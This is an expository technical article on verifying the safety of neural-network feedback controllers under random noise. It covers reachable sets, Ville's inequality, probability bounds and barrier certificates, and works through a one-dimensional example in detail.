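# Verifying the safety of learned controllers under random noise: proofs with probability one and bounds on the probability of safety

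## The controlled system, its noise and the safety questions

A feedback controller measures the state of a physical system, chooses an action, and repeats this at every time step. For most of the history of control engineering, people used equations to derive the rule that turns a measurement into an action. Many now train a neural network to supply this rule, usually by deep reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error to increase a reward. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists robotic manipulation, locomotion and autonomous driving as applications. A trained network can pass every test and still steer the system into a collision from a state that nobody tried. Formal verification tries to rule this out by mathematical proof.

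A long enough run of bad sensor readings will defeat many reasonable controllers, so a system with noisy measurements can often reach an unsafe state. Knowing only that it can does not distinguish a controller that fails every minute from one that fails once in a century, but the probability of failure does. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool, UniQQ, that first tries to prove that the system is safe with probability one. If the attempt fails, UniQQ computes proven lower and upper bounds on the probability of safety. Both steps search for a certificate, which *Formal Verification of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates* (Zhi, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes as a mathematical object whose existence alone guarantees the property in question.

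### The closed loop

At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, … the system has a true state s, a list of numbers such as the position and speed of a cart. The sensor delivers s + δ, where δ is a random error with probability distribution μ. The controller π computes the action π(s + δ), and the system moves to the next state

s' = f(s, π(s + δ)),

where the function f describes the physics. The system and its controller taken together form the closed loop: the state and the noise value determine the next state. Without noise the formula shrinks to s' = f(s, π(s)), the setting of Lv and colleagues, and each initial state has exactly one future.

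The formula uses the exact state to compute the cart's motion and a reading of the state, which contains an error, to compute the controller's push. A wrong reading makes the controller push the cart wrongly, but the cart still moves from its true position. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same setup, except that an adversary chooses the error instead of it being random.

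A one-dimensional example is small enough to check by hand. The plant (the system before anyone attaches a controller) is s' = 1.2s + u, where u is the action. With u = 0 the state grows by a fifth at each step, and a start at 0.2 passes 1 on the ninth. The controller is u = −0.7(s + δ), a linear rule that stands in for a neural network. Substitution gives

s' = 1.2s − 0.7(s + δ) = 0.5s − 0.7δ.

The noise δ is uniform on the interval [−r, r]. The system starts in a state with |s| ≤ 0.2 and must never enter the unsafe set, which consists of all states with |s| ≥ 1. If r = 0, the state halves at every step, so the system never enters the unsafe set. If r = 1, one step from 0.2 can end anywhere between −0.6 and 0.8.

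The factor 0.7 in front of δ comes from the controller, so the noise affects the next state only by changing the controller's action. Suppose the motor cannot deliver an action outside [−0.5, 0.5], and take s = 0.9 with r = 0.1. Every possible reading lies between 0.8 and 1.0, and for all of them the controller outputs an action below −0.5, so the motor delivers −0.5. The next state is then exactly 1.08 − 0.5 = 0.58, regardless of the noise.

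Process noise, unlike observation noise, acts directly on the physics, as a gust of wind does, so it moves the system whatever the controller does. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, model it as a third input to the dynamics, s' = f(s, π(s), ω). In the linear example the two models are hard to tell apart, because setting ω = −0.7δ turns one into the other. They differ with the limited motor, because a gust would still shift the state away from 0.58. Real systems usually have both kinds of noise, and Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026), in *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, write them as separate terms. The distinction matters less for proofs than for modelling, because a theorem that uses only the map from state and noise value to next state covers either model.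 Results about process noise therefore carry over to noisy observation with little change.

The observation model is narrow in two other respects. First, the controller π has no memory and acts only on the current reading. Zhao and colleagues let their controller use the whole history of measurements, through a Kalman filter that maintains a running estimate of the state. With such a controller, the distribution of the next state depends on the filter's memory as well as on s, so the theory applies only if that memory is included in the state. Second, the sensor model s + δ is simple. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write the observation as a general function h(s, ξ), where h is a camera and ξ stands for lighting and weather. They remark that the verification literature has concentrated on controllers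 that read the state exactly.

### What the model assumes

Zhi and colleagues assume that the state space S is compact, meaning closed and bounded, and that f and π are Lipschitz continuous, meaning their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. For the example controller this multiple is 0.7, so two readings that differ by 0.1 produce actions that differ by 0.07. Under these assumptions, a computer can prove an inequality for every state by checking that it holds with some margin at finitely many grid points. Žikelić and colleagues call the two assumptions common in control theory.

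The state must also stay inside S, a property called forward invariance. Zhi and colleagues ensure this by defining f as a function whose values lie in S. In the example with r = 1, the interval S = [−2, 2] is forward invariant, because from any state in S the next state has absolute value at most 0.5 · 2 + 0.7 = 1.7. The safety questions don't require full forward invariance. They concern the first entry into the unsafe set, so S only has to contain every state reachable in one step from a safe one. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) uses this weaker condition for a two-dimensional system restricted to the square [−1, 1]², and computes on the larger box [−1.2, 1.2] × [−1.51, 1.51]. For the one-dimensional example with r = 1, the corresponding interval is [−1.2, 1.2].

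The reading s + δ can lie outside S even when s is inside it. For example, a true state of 1.9 with an error of 0.5 gives a reading of 2.4. Zhi and colleagues define π only on S, which does little harm because a neural network also accepts inputs outside S. However, the Lipschitz assumption has to hold for the readings as well as the states.

The noise draws are independent from one step to the next, an assumption that *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) states explicitly for process noise. Independence can change the probability of permanent safety even when each single error has the same distribution. In the example with r = 1 and a start at 0, suppose first that the sensor has a constant bias, so the error δ is drawn once and never changes. The state then approaches −1.4δ and enters the unsafe set exactly when |δ| exceeds 5/7, so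 the system stays safe forever with probability 5/7, about 0.71. Now suppose that a fresh error is drawn at every step. From any safe state, three errors in a row between −1 and −0.95 push the state past 1. Such a run has a probability of only 1 in 64,000, but it can occur in every new block of three steps, so the system eventually fails with probability one.

The support of the noise, written W, is the smallest closed set that contains δ with probability one. For uniform noise it is the interval [−r, r]. For Gaussian noise it is the whole real line, because errors of any size can occur. Zhi and colleagues require either bounded support or noise whose components are independent of one another. The second option formally allows Gaussian noise, but such noise is hard to reconcile with a compact state space. In the example, Gaussian errors can move the state arbitrarily far, so no bounded S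 is forward invariant.

Researchers disagree about how often it is realistic to assume that noise has bounded support. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes known bounds on disturbances as uncommon in practice and cites Kalman filtering as a source of potentially unbounded errors. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) concludes that a guarantee with a stated probability suits a system with Gaussian noise better than a worst-case guarantee.

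### Three questions about safety

Almost-sure safety is a yes-or-no property. It holds if, from every initial state, the system has probability one of never entering the unsafe set. For a given initial state, the safety probability over unlimited time is the probability that the system never enters the unsafe set, and the safety probability over T steps is the probability that it has not entered by step T. Zhao and colleagues define the T-step probability through its complement, the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps.

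The example with r = 1 shows how much depends on the horizon, the number of steps a guarantee covers. One step cannot reach the unsafe set from any permitted start, because 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.8. Two steps can. After two steps the state is

s₂ = 0.25s₀ − 0.35δ₀ − 0.7δ₁,

and the pair (δ₀, δ₁) is uniform on a square of area 4. From s₀ = 0.2, the pairs that lead to |s₂| ≥ 1 fill a triangle of area 1/49 in one corner of that square. The failure probability is therefore 1/196, and the safety probability over two steps is about 0.9949. From s₀ = 0 the same calculation gives two smaller triangles and a safety probability of about 0.9974. Over unlimited time the figure is 0 from either start.

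The safety probability cannot increase as the horizon T grows, so a lower bound for unlimited time also holds for every finite T, and an upper bound for any finite T also holds for unlimited time. A lower bound for a finite T may not hold for unlimited time, and an upper bound for unlimited time may not hold for a finite T.

Nobody can compute the exact safety probability for a real network, so a reviewer deciding whether to approve the controller has to rely on proven bounds. Suppose the requirement is a safety probability of at least 0.99. A lower bound of 0.995 justifies approval, assuming the model is accurate, because the true probability is at least that high. An upper bound of 0.97 justifies rejection because the controller fails the requirement, and a better proof cannot change that. A lower bound of 0.95 with an upper bound of 0.999 justifies neither decision, since the controller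 may meet the requirement but have a loose lower bound, or it may fail. The reviewer may need both kinds of bound because only a lower bound can show that a controller meets the requirement and only an upper bound can show that it doesn't.

Requirements of this form usually cover all initial states. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) requires the probability of success to be at least a threshold ρ from every initial state. Approving a controller therefore takes a lower bound of at least ρ that holds for all initial states, whereas rejecting it takes only one initial state with an upper bound below ρ. If the two-step requirement in the example were 0.996, the controller would fail because of the start at 0.2, even though the start at 0 passes. Because the probability depends on the initial state, an interval of bounds that covers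 all initial states, the form Zhi and colleagues use in their definitions, has some width even if every probability is computed exactly. In the example, it could not be narrower than 0.9949 to 0.9974.

A reviewer can conclude nothing from a proven lower bound of 0 on the probability of safety, because that bound is correct for every system, including perfectly safe ones. Zhi and colleagues write that a zero lower bound over unlimited time indicates that the system reaches the unsafe region at some finite step. That would follow if the true probability of safety were 0, but the bound doesn't establish this.

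### "With probability one" and "for every noise value"

Safety with probability one does not imply safety for every noise value, though the literature sometimes uses the two interchangeably. Consider the example with r = 1 and a start at 0, but with the unsafe set reduced to the single point 0.5. At every step after the start, the state has a continuous distribution, so it equals 0.5 with probability zero. Since there are countably many steps, the probability that it ever equals 0.5 is also zero, and the system is safe with probability one. But the noise value δ = −5/7 lies in the support, and if it occurs at the first step, the state lands exactly on 0.5, so the system is not safe for every noise value.

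Conversely, if no sequence of noise values from the support leads to the unsafe set, the system is safe with probability one, because the noise stays in its support with probability one. Safety for every noise value is the stronger property. Akinwande and colleagues use a version of it without probabilities, in which the system counts as safe only if it is safe under every environmental condition in a given set. Zhi and colleagues define almost-sure safety in words as safety with probability one, but their formula requires every trajectory to avoid the unsafe set.

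The difference nearly disappears when the unsafe set has some thickness. If f and π are continuous and some finite sequence of noise values in the support drives the system into the interior of the unsafe set, all sufficiently similar sequences do the same, and together they have positive probability. With the original unsafe set |s| ≥ 1, the two properties can differ only over trajectories that reach 1 or −1 but go no further. Checking every noise value in the support is therefore only slightly stricter than requiring safety with probability one.

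### Expectations, supermartingales and Ville's inequality

The probability bounds rest on a piece of classical probability theory about quantities that fall on average. Let B be a function that assigns a number to each state. The expectation of B at the next step given the current state s, written E[B(s') | s], is the average of B(f(s, π(s + δ))) over the noise. For B(s) = s² in the running example it is

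E[(s')² | s] = 0.25s² + 0.49 · r²/3,

because the cross term averages to zero and r²/3 is the variance of the uniform noise. Take r = 1. At s = 0.8 the current value is 0.64 and the expected next value about 0.32, a clear decrease on average, even though an unlucky error can take the state to 1.1 and the value to 1.21. At s = 0.1 the current value is 0.01 and the expected next value about 0.17. Near zero the noise pushes the state outward faster than the controller pulls it back, and the changeover comes at |s| = 7/15, about 0.47.

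A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its current value. For a submartingale, the expected next value is never below the current one. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that approaches its target in steps of 0.01 and sometimes slips back by the same distance. If it slips with probability 1/4, its distance to the target falls by 0.005 per step on average, so the distance is a supermartingale. On a slope where it slips with probability 3/4, the distance grows by 0.005 per step on average, so it behaves as a submartingale while the robot is there.

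Safety depends only on the first entry into the unsafe set, so the proofs stop the sequence of states at that moment. If the states in the running example are 0.2, 0.7, 1.02, 0.3, the stopped sequence is 0.2, 0.7, 1.02, 1.02 and stays at 1.02, because returning to 0.3 does not undo the failure. Stopping also means that the condition on the expected next value needs checking only at safe states, since a stopped value cannot rise.

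A supermartingale is a random process that does not rise on average. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, bounds the probability that a non-negative supermartingale starting at x ever reaches a level c > 0. That probability is at most x/c. For example, a gambler who starts with 10 coins and plays fair games without credit has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever holding 100.

To prove this, we stop the sequence when it first reaches c, or after n steps if it has not reached c by then. Stopping cannot raise the expected value of a supermartingale, so the expected value at the stop is at most x. If p is the probability that the sequence reaches c within n steps, the expected value at the stop is also at least c · p, because the stopped value is at least c when the sequence reaches c and at least 0 otherwise. Hence c · p ≤ x. This holds for every n, so it also holds over unlimited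 time.

Ville's inequality requires the process to be non-negative. Without that condition, a gambler with unlimited credit who bets one coin on each toss of a fair coin reaches any target with probability one, because debt never forces the gambler to stop. The inequality also covers all times at once. If a non-negative function of the state is at least 1 throughout the unsafe set and never rises on average before the first entry, then a start where its value is 0.1 has a safety probability of at least 0.9 over unlimited time. Bounding the probability of being unsafe separately at each step and adding the results would give 20 · 0.1 = 2 after twenty steps, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1, while Ville's bound stays at 0.1 for any number of steps.

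## What reachable-set analysis can and cannot establish under noise

Reachable-set analysis doesn't require finding a suitable function of the state, as applying Ville's inequality does. For each time step, it computes a set that contains every state the system could be in, and the system is safe if none of these sets intersects the unsafe set. Zhi and colleagues note that most verification of neural controllers works this way, and they argue that its yes-or-no answers are inadequate when sensors are noisy. Their argument holds for some kinds of noise and some time horizons, but not in general.

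### How a set passes through the network and the physics

Each step of the analysis starts from a set of possible states. Adding every possible sensor error to these states gives the set of possible readings, which the network turns into a set of possible actions. The function f then turns the states and actions into a set of possible next states, and the next step starts from that set.

In the running example with r = 0.8, the initial state lies in [−0.2, 0.2] and the noise term 0.7δ lies in [−0.56, 0.56]. The largest possible |s| after one step is therefore 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.56 = 0.66. It is 0.5 · 0.66 + 0.56 = 0.89 after two steps and 1.005 after three. So the system cannot be unsafe at step 1 or 2, but it could be at step 3.

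This calculation used the simplified formula s' = 0.5s − 0.7δ. A real network has no such formula, so the analysis has to go through it layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies an activation function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. These steps are easy to carry out on intervals. For example, the ReLU turns [−1, 2] into [0, 2]. But intervals do not record how quantities depend on one another. Suppose we compute the intervals for the state and the action separately in the example without noise. For s in [−0.2, 0.2], the term 1.2s lies in [−0.24, 0.24] and the action −0.7s in [−0.14, 0.14], so their sum lies in [−0.38, 0.38]. The true set is [−0.1, 0.1]. The computed interval is larger because it includes combinations such as s = 0.2 with an action of 0.14, which would push the state outward and which this controller never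 produces. The half-width grows by a factor of 1.9 per step and reaches 1.37 at the third, which raises a false alarm even though the system halves its state at every step.

A zonotope keeps the dependence between state and action. It is the set of all points c + α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ, where c and the gᵢ are fixed vectors and each αᵢ ranges over [−1, 1]. Writing the state as s = 0.2α makes the action −0.14α with the same α, so the next state is correctly computed as 0.24α − 0.14α = 0.1α. Zonotopes also avoid the wrapping effect, which is the growth in error from repeatedly enclosing a rotated set in an upright box. If the dynamics turn a square by 45 degrees at each step and the analysis draws an upright box around each result, the box widens by a factor of √2 per step. After eight steps the square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide. A zonotope represents the turned square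 exactly at each step.

Activation functions are nonlinear, so a zonotope can only enclose their output approximately. A Taylor model can also represent curves, because it consists of a polynomial in the initial state plus a remainder, an interval that contains the approximation error. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that passes Taylor models through a network one layer at a time. It can replace a ReLU by a Bernstein polynomial, which in its simplest form is the straight line between the two end points. On [−1, 2] this line is (2/3)(x + 1). The ReLU never lies above it, and the largest gap is 2/3, at x = 0, so the tool lowers the line by 1/3 and adds the remainder [−1/3, 1/3]. Unlike the interval [0, 2], the result still shows that larger inputs give larger outputs.

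*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) takes a different approach for networks with the sigmoid activation σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A quantity g that starts at 1/2 and changes at the rate x · g(1 − g) equals σ(x) after one unit of time, so a differential equation can represent each neuron. Verisig turns the whole network into a hybrid system, which switches between several sets of differential equations. It then combines this system with the equations of the plant and runs an existing reachability tool, such as Flow*, on the result. Ivanov and colleagues used it to verify that one controller drives an underpowered car up a hill and that another steers a quadrotor past obstacles.

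Reachable-set analysis can account for perturbations by adding the interval of possible errors to the network's input at every step. Zhi and colleagues object that both tools ignore perturbations, but this is true only of how the tools' developers presented them. In the running example with r = 0.8, the Taylor models for the first three states are 0.5s₀ + [−0.56, 0.56], 0.25s₀ + [−0.84, 0.84] and 0.125s₀ + [−0.98, 0.98]. With |s₀| ≤ 0.2, they give the same half-widths as before, 0.66, 0.89 and 1.005.

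### What a "safe" answer proves

Huang and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide, for every system with a neural controller, whether it ever reaches a given state. Practical tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) say that the system is guaranteed never to leave the computed set if the bounds on its dynamics are correct. They demonstrate the method on an aircraft collision avoidance problem.

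If none of the reachable sets for steps 0 to T intersects the unsafe set, then no sequence of noise values from the support leads to a failure within T steps. This guarantee is slightly stronger than safety with probability one over that horizon.

A reachable-set proof of safety requires the computed set to contain every state the system can reach. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) uses reachable sets under bounded noise to build controllers that complete a task with probability one. One of its procedures samples states from the current set and simulates the next state of each. The samples can miss the worst case, so a set drawn around them supports a proof only if it is enlarged by a margin that accounts for the states between samples.

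An overlap with the unsafe set is much weaker evidence, because it may come from a real danger or from the approximation. Huang and colleagues therefore label such cases "Unknown" instead of "unsafe". They use the same label when the tool stops early because its sets have grown too large.

### A failure that is possible but very unlikely

The intervals in the running example are exact, so the alarm at step 3 is real. The state at that step is

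s₃ = 0.125s₀ − 0.175δ₀ − 0.35δ₁ − 0.7δ₂.

From s₀ = 0.2 the largest value is 0.025 + 0.98 = 1.005, which occurs when all three errors equal −0.8. Let yᵢ = δᵢ + 0.8 be the distance of each error from that extreme. The state is unsafe exactly when these distances use up no more than the surplus of 0.005:

0.175y₀ + 0.35y₁ + 0.7y₂ ≤ 0.005, with every yᵢ ≥ 0.

The lower limit −1 plays no part, because the smallest possible value of s₃ is −0.955. The inequality cuts a small tetrahedron out of one corner of the noise cube. Its edges along the three axes have lengths 0.005/0.175 = 1/35, 0.005/0.35 = 1/70 and 0.005/0.7 = 1/140, so its volume is

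(1/6) · (1/35) · (1/70) · (1/140) = 1/2,058,000.

The cube has side 1.6 and volume 4.096. Since the errors are uniform and independent, the probability of being unsafe at step 3 is the ratio of the two volumes, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 8.4 million. The system is certain to be safe at steps 1 and 2, so this is also the probability of failing within three steps.

With r = 1, the failure probability over two steps from the same start is 1/196, more than 40,000 times as high. Reachable-set analysis shows that failure is possible in both cases, so the sets alone can't be used to distinguish the two systems. Yet a reviewer who requires a safety probability of 0.999 over these horizons should approve the system with r = 0.8 and reject the one with r = 1. The possibility of failure matters more if an attacker picks the errors, since three readings with an error of −0.8 always cause the failure.

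### How the approximation error grows

For real networks the sets are not exact, and the error at each step carries into the next. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of this on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. POLAR computed 50 control steps in 1,271 seconds. Another tool, Verisig 2.0, took more than five hours to compute three steps, and its remainders reached 10¹⁵ at the fourth. NNV ran out of memory during the first step.

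POLAR's advantage comes partly from storing the remainder together with the matrices that act on it, instead of enclosing the remainder in a new box at every layer. This avoids the wrapping effect for the linear part of the computation. For an initial set of radius 0.2 and polynomials of degree 4, it reduced the remainder of one state variable after 50 steps from 0.005 to 0.0009.

The analysis is very sensitive to the size of the initial set. In the same experiment, with all of POLAR's techniques in use, increasing the set's radius from 0.1 to 0.2 made the final remainder about four times as wide. Increasing the radius from 0.2 to 0.4 made the remainder about 46 times as wide and more than tripled the running time. Sensor noise will probably make the analysis harder, because it adds uncertainty at every step, beyond the uncertainty about the initial state.

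*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes two ways to reduce the error: propagating the set through several steps at once, without boxing the intermediate results, and dividing the initial set into smaller pieces. Dividing the initial set also helps in the running example, even though there is no approximation error to remove. For r = 0.8, a start with |s₀| below 0.16 cannot fail by step 3, since 0.125 · 0.16 + 0.98 = 1. Analysing the pieces separately therefore shows that four fifths of the initial interval is safe through step 3, leaving only the two ends unresolved.

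### Unlimited time and unbounded noise

Computing reachable sets one step at a time covers only finitely many steps. A proof for all time needs an invariant set, one that the system cannot leave. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) gives the standard conditions: the set contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and every transition from a state in the set ends in the set.

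In the running example, every transition from the interval [−c, c] stays inside it if 0.5c + 0.7r ≤ c, that is, if c ≥ 1.4r. With r = 0.7, the interval [−0.98, 0.98] satisfies all three conditions, so the system is safe forever despite errors up to 3.5 times as large as the largest initial state. With r = 0.8, c would have to be at least 1.12, so the interval would include unsafe states. No set of another shape would work either, because a run of extreme errors eventually pushes the state past 1, as with r = 1. Five errors in a row close to −0.8 are enough from any safe state. Failure, which was very unlikely over three steps, is therefore certain over unlimited time.

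When the controller is a neural network, the hard part is checking that transitions from the candidate set stay in it. Zhou and Tripakis divide the set into pieces. For each piece, a network verifier computes a range that contains the controller's outputs. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas about numbers, then checks that the physics keeps the next state in the set for every state in the piece and every output in the range. If the check fails, the algorithm divides the piece further. It settled every case in their experiments within seconds, for networks of up to two layers of 1,024 neurons, whereas checking the whole condition at once timed out after an hour for networks larger than two layers of 56. Their experiments include environments in which several next states are possible, which is how a worst-case analysis treats bounded process noise. However, the user has to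 supply the candidate set. A barrier certificate that satisfies its conditions for every noise value in the support describes such a set by an inequality, and a computer can search for the certificate.

Gaussian noise makes every real number reachable after one step of the running example, so reachable-set analysis alone cannot prove safety. The usual solution is to cut the noise off at some level and account separately for the probability of exceeding it. If the errors are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the state stays within [−0.98, 0.98] as long as no error exceeds 0.7 in absolute value. A single error exceeds 0.7 with probability about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², so the probability that any error does so in a million steps is at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. The safety probability over a million steps is therefore at least 0.999997. This bound requires only a reachable-set argument and the tail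 of the Gaussian distribution. It does not extend to unlimited time, over which the true safety probability is 0.

The same idea works with sets that contain the state with a stated probability instead of for certain. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) computes the smallest such ellipsoid that its method can prove for the next state of a linear system. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The demonstration covers one step of a system whose controller has three hidden neurons, which is a much simpler case than the quadrotor.

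### Sets that carry probabilities

The tetrahedron calculation worked because the formula for s₃ kept each error as a separate variable, which the interval [−1.005, 1.005] does not. Probabilistic star sets generalize this approach. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a probabilistic star, or ProbStar, by a centre c, a matrix V, linear constraints Cα ≤ d and a Gaussian distribution for the vector α. The ProbStar represents the states c + Vα for all α that satisfy the constraints, and its probability is the probability that α satisfies them.

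A linear layer changes only c and V. At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the star splits in two, and each half gets one more constraint that records the sign. If the unsafe set has straight edges, it adds further constraints at the end. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of the pieces that remain. In the running example, α would consist of the three errors and the constraints would describe the tetrahedron, though the distribution there is uniform. The method can be exact, but every ReLU may double the number of pieces, and in a closed loop every time step adds new noise variables to α.

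Bounding the probability from both sides takes less computation. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probabilities of a network's outputs and refines them step by step. Branch-and-bound methods like this one divide the input space into boxes and keep dividing the undecided ones. For the tetrahedron in the corner of the noise cube, two boxes are enough to give rough bounds. The smallest box that encloses the tetrahedron has six times its volume, and a box with edges a third as long fits inside it, so the failure probability lies between 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 7.1 × 10⁻⁷. The paper treats a single network, not a closed loop. Applying the idea to T steps would mean treating all T errors as inputs, and the number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of inputs.

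### Dividing the states into cells

Another way to obtain probabilities is to divide the states into cells instead of dividing the noise. In the running example with r = 1, a start at 0.2 and two steps, the exact failure probability is 1/196. The system can fail at step 2 only if step 1 ends in [0.6, 0.8], which has probability 1/7. From there, the probability of failing at the next step rises from 0 at 0.6 to 1/14 at 0.8. An analysis that treats [0.6, 0.8] as a single cell has to use 1/14 for the whole cell, so its bound is 1/7 · 1/14 = 1/98, twice the true value. With n equal cells the bound is (1 + 1/n)/196, so ten cells bring it within 10 per cent of the true value. At ten cells per state variable, however, each extra variable multiplies the number of cells by ten.

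The result is a Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states in which each step is a choice followed by a random transition. The choice represents the unknown position within the cell, and assuming the worst choice at every step gives an upper bound on the failure probability. Sometimes the transition probabilities are uncertain too. For example, from a start anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2, the probability of landing in [0.6, 0.8] ranges from 0.107 to 0.143. An interval Markov decision process assigns such a range to each transition.

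Zhi and colleagues complain about the computing time this approach needs, citing 50 minutes for 7 steps. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) reports that figure for verifying a controller that balances a pendulum. The model had about 160,000 states at first and 225,000 after refinement. Verifying a controller for a cart that balances a pole took about 30 minutes for the same horizon. Zhi and colleagues describe the models as interval Markov decision processes, but the paper used ordinary ones. The randomness came from a faulty actuator that carried out each action twice with probability 0.2, not from sensor noise. Each state therefore had only a few possible successors, whereas continuous sensor noise gives it infinitely many.

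Two years later, Bacci and Parker (2022) presented the interval version in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied controllers that choose their actions at random, with probabilities that vary within a cell. With a limit of three hours per run, they reached 20 steps for a bouncing ball, 7 for a car following another, and 6 for a pendulum. The successful runs took 1 to 176 minutes on a four-core desktop computer.

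| System | Steps | Running time (minutes) | Upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small initial set | 20 | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| Bouncing ball, large initial set | 20 | 30 to 111 | 0 to 0.63 |
| Car following another | 7 | 29 to 176 | 0.031 to 0.62 |
| Pendulum | 6 | 69 to 71 | 0.057 |

The spread of the bounds matters as much as the running time. For the car, an upper bound of 0.62 on the probability of failure took 29 minutes to compute, and a bound of 0.031 took 152 minutes. Both are correct for the same controller, but a reviewer who tolerates a failure probability of 0.05 could approve it only with the slower analysis. No run could justify rejecting the controller, because these are only upper bounds, and Bacci and Parker warn that the smaller value their model also yields is not necessarily a lower bound.

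These times come from prototypes built in 2020 and 2022, so they are little evidence of what a current implementation could do. Worst-case analysis has since moved towards use during operation. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) over-approximates the reachable sets of robots whose dynamics model and controller may both contain neural networks, and aims to do this fast enough for a planner to repeat it while the robot runs. It assumes bounded uncertainty and a finite horizon, so it still gives the possible states without their probabilities.

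## Proving safety with probability one

A barrier certificate describes an invariant set by a single function B, which is at most zero inside the set and positive outside it. Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates for continuous-time systems in 2004, and they and Pappas soon extended the idea to random systems (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025, *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*). UniQQ starts with a version of the certificate that covers every possible noise value.

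### The conditions and the proof

Zhi and colleagues look for a function B and a constant λ, with 0 < λ ≤ 1, such that

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s,
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s,
- B(s') ≤ (1 − λ)B(s) for every state s in S and every noise value δ in the support W, where s' = f(s, π(s + δ)) is the next state.

The last of these is the step condition. Together, the three conditions prove safety. Suppose B(s) ≤ 0 at the current state. Since 1 − λ is not negative, (1 − λ)B(s) is at most 0, so by the step condition B(s') ≤ 0 whichever noise value in the support occurs. B is at most 0 at the start, so it stays at most 0 at every later step. Every unsafe state has a positive value of B, so the system never enters the unsafe set as long as the noise stays in its support, which happens with probability one.

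This proof uses no expectations and depends on the noise distribution only through its support. Suppose two sensors both have errors with support [−0.5, 0.5], but one sensor's errors are uniformly distributed and the other's are nearly always within 0.01 of zero. Then a certificate for either sensor is also valid for the other.

The constant λ controls how much B may change in one step. Inside the set, where B is negative, a larger λ lets B rise further. For example, a value of −0.6 may rise to −0.3 with λ = 0.5 and to 0 with λ = 1. Outside the set, where B is positive, a larger λ requires B to fall further, so with λ = 0.5 a value of 0.6 must drop to 0.3 or lower. The proof would also work with λ = 0, but B could then never rise, which is hard to guarantee near the middle of the safe region, where noise tends to push the state outward.

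The proof never uses the step condition at states where B is positive, and imposing it there can rule out a certificate for a safe system. Take the plant s' = 1.2s + u with the motor that cannot deliver an action outside [−0.5, 0.5], and let r = 0.1. If this system starts with |s| ≤ 0.2, it never leaves [−0.2, 0.2]. But at s = 2.5 the motor delivers −0.5 for every reading, so the next state is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 again. That state is unsafe, so B(2.5) must be positive. The step condition also requires B(2.5) ≤ (1 − λ)B(2.5), which no positive number satisfies, so no certificate exists if S contains 2.5. We can avoid this by choosing a smaller S, such as [−2, 2], or by requiring only that B(s) ≤ 0 implies B(s') ≤ 0. The same proof works with this weaker step condition.

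### The threshold in the running example

For the loop s' = 0.5s − 0.7δ, a natural candidate is B(s) = |s| − c with λ = 0.5. The worst noise value gives |s'| = 0.5|s| + 0.7r, so the step condition becomes

0.5|s| + 0.7r − c ≤ 0.5(|s| − c).

The terms in |s| cancel and leave c ≥ 1.4r. The initial states require c ≥ 0.2 and the unsafe states require c < 1. A suitable c exists exactly when 1.4r < 1, or r < 5/7 (about 0.714). For r = 0.5, any c with 0.7 ≤ c < 1 works. The states with B(s) ≤ 0 form the interval [−c, c], the same invariant interval as in the worst-case analysis.

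The choice λ = 0.5 matches the rate at which this loop shrinks the state, and other choices do worse with the same B. With λ = 0.25, the step condition is hardest to meet at s = 0, where it requires c ≥ 2.8r, so the proof works only for r below 5/14. With λ = 0.75 and S = [−2, 2], the condition is hardest to meet at the ends of S, and the limit is again 5/14. Both values halve the amount of noise that B can handle compared with λ = 0.5.

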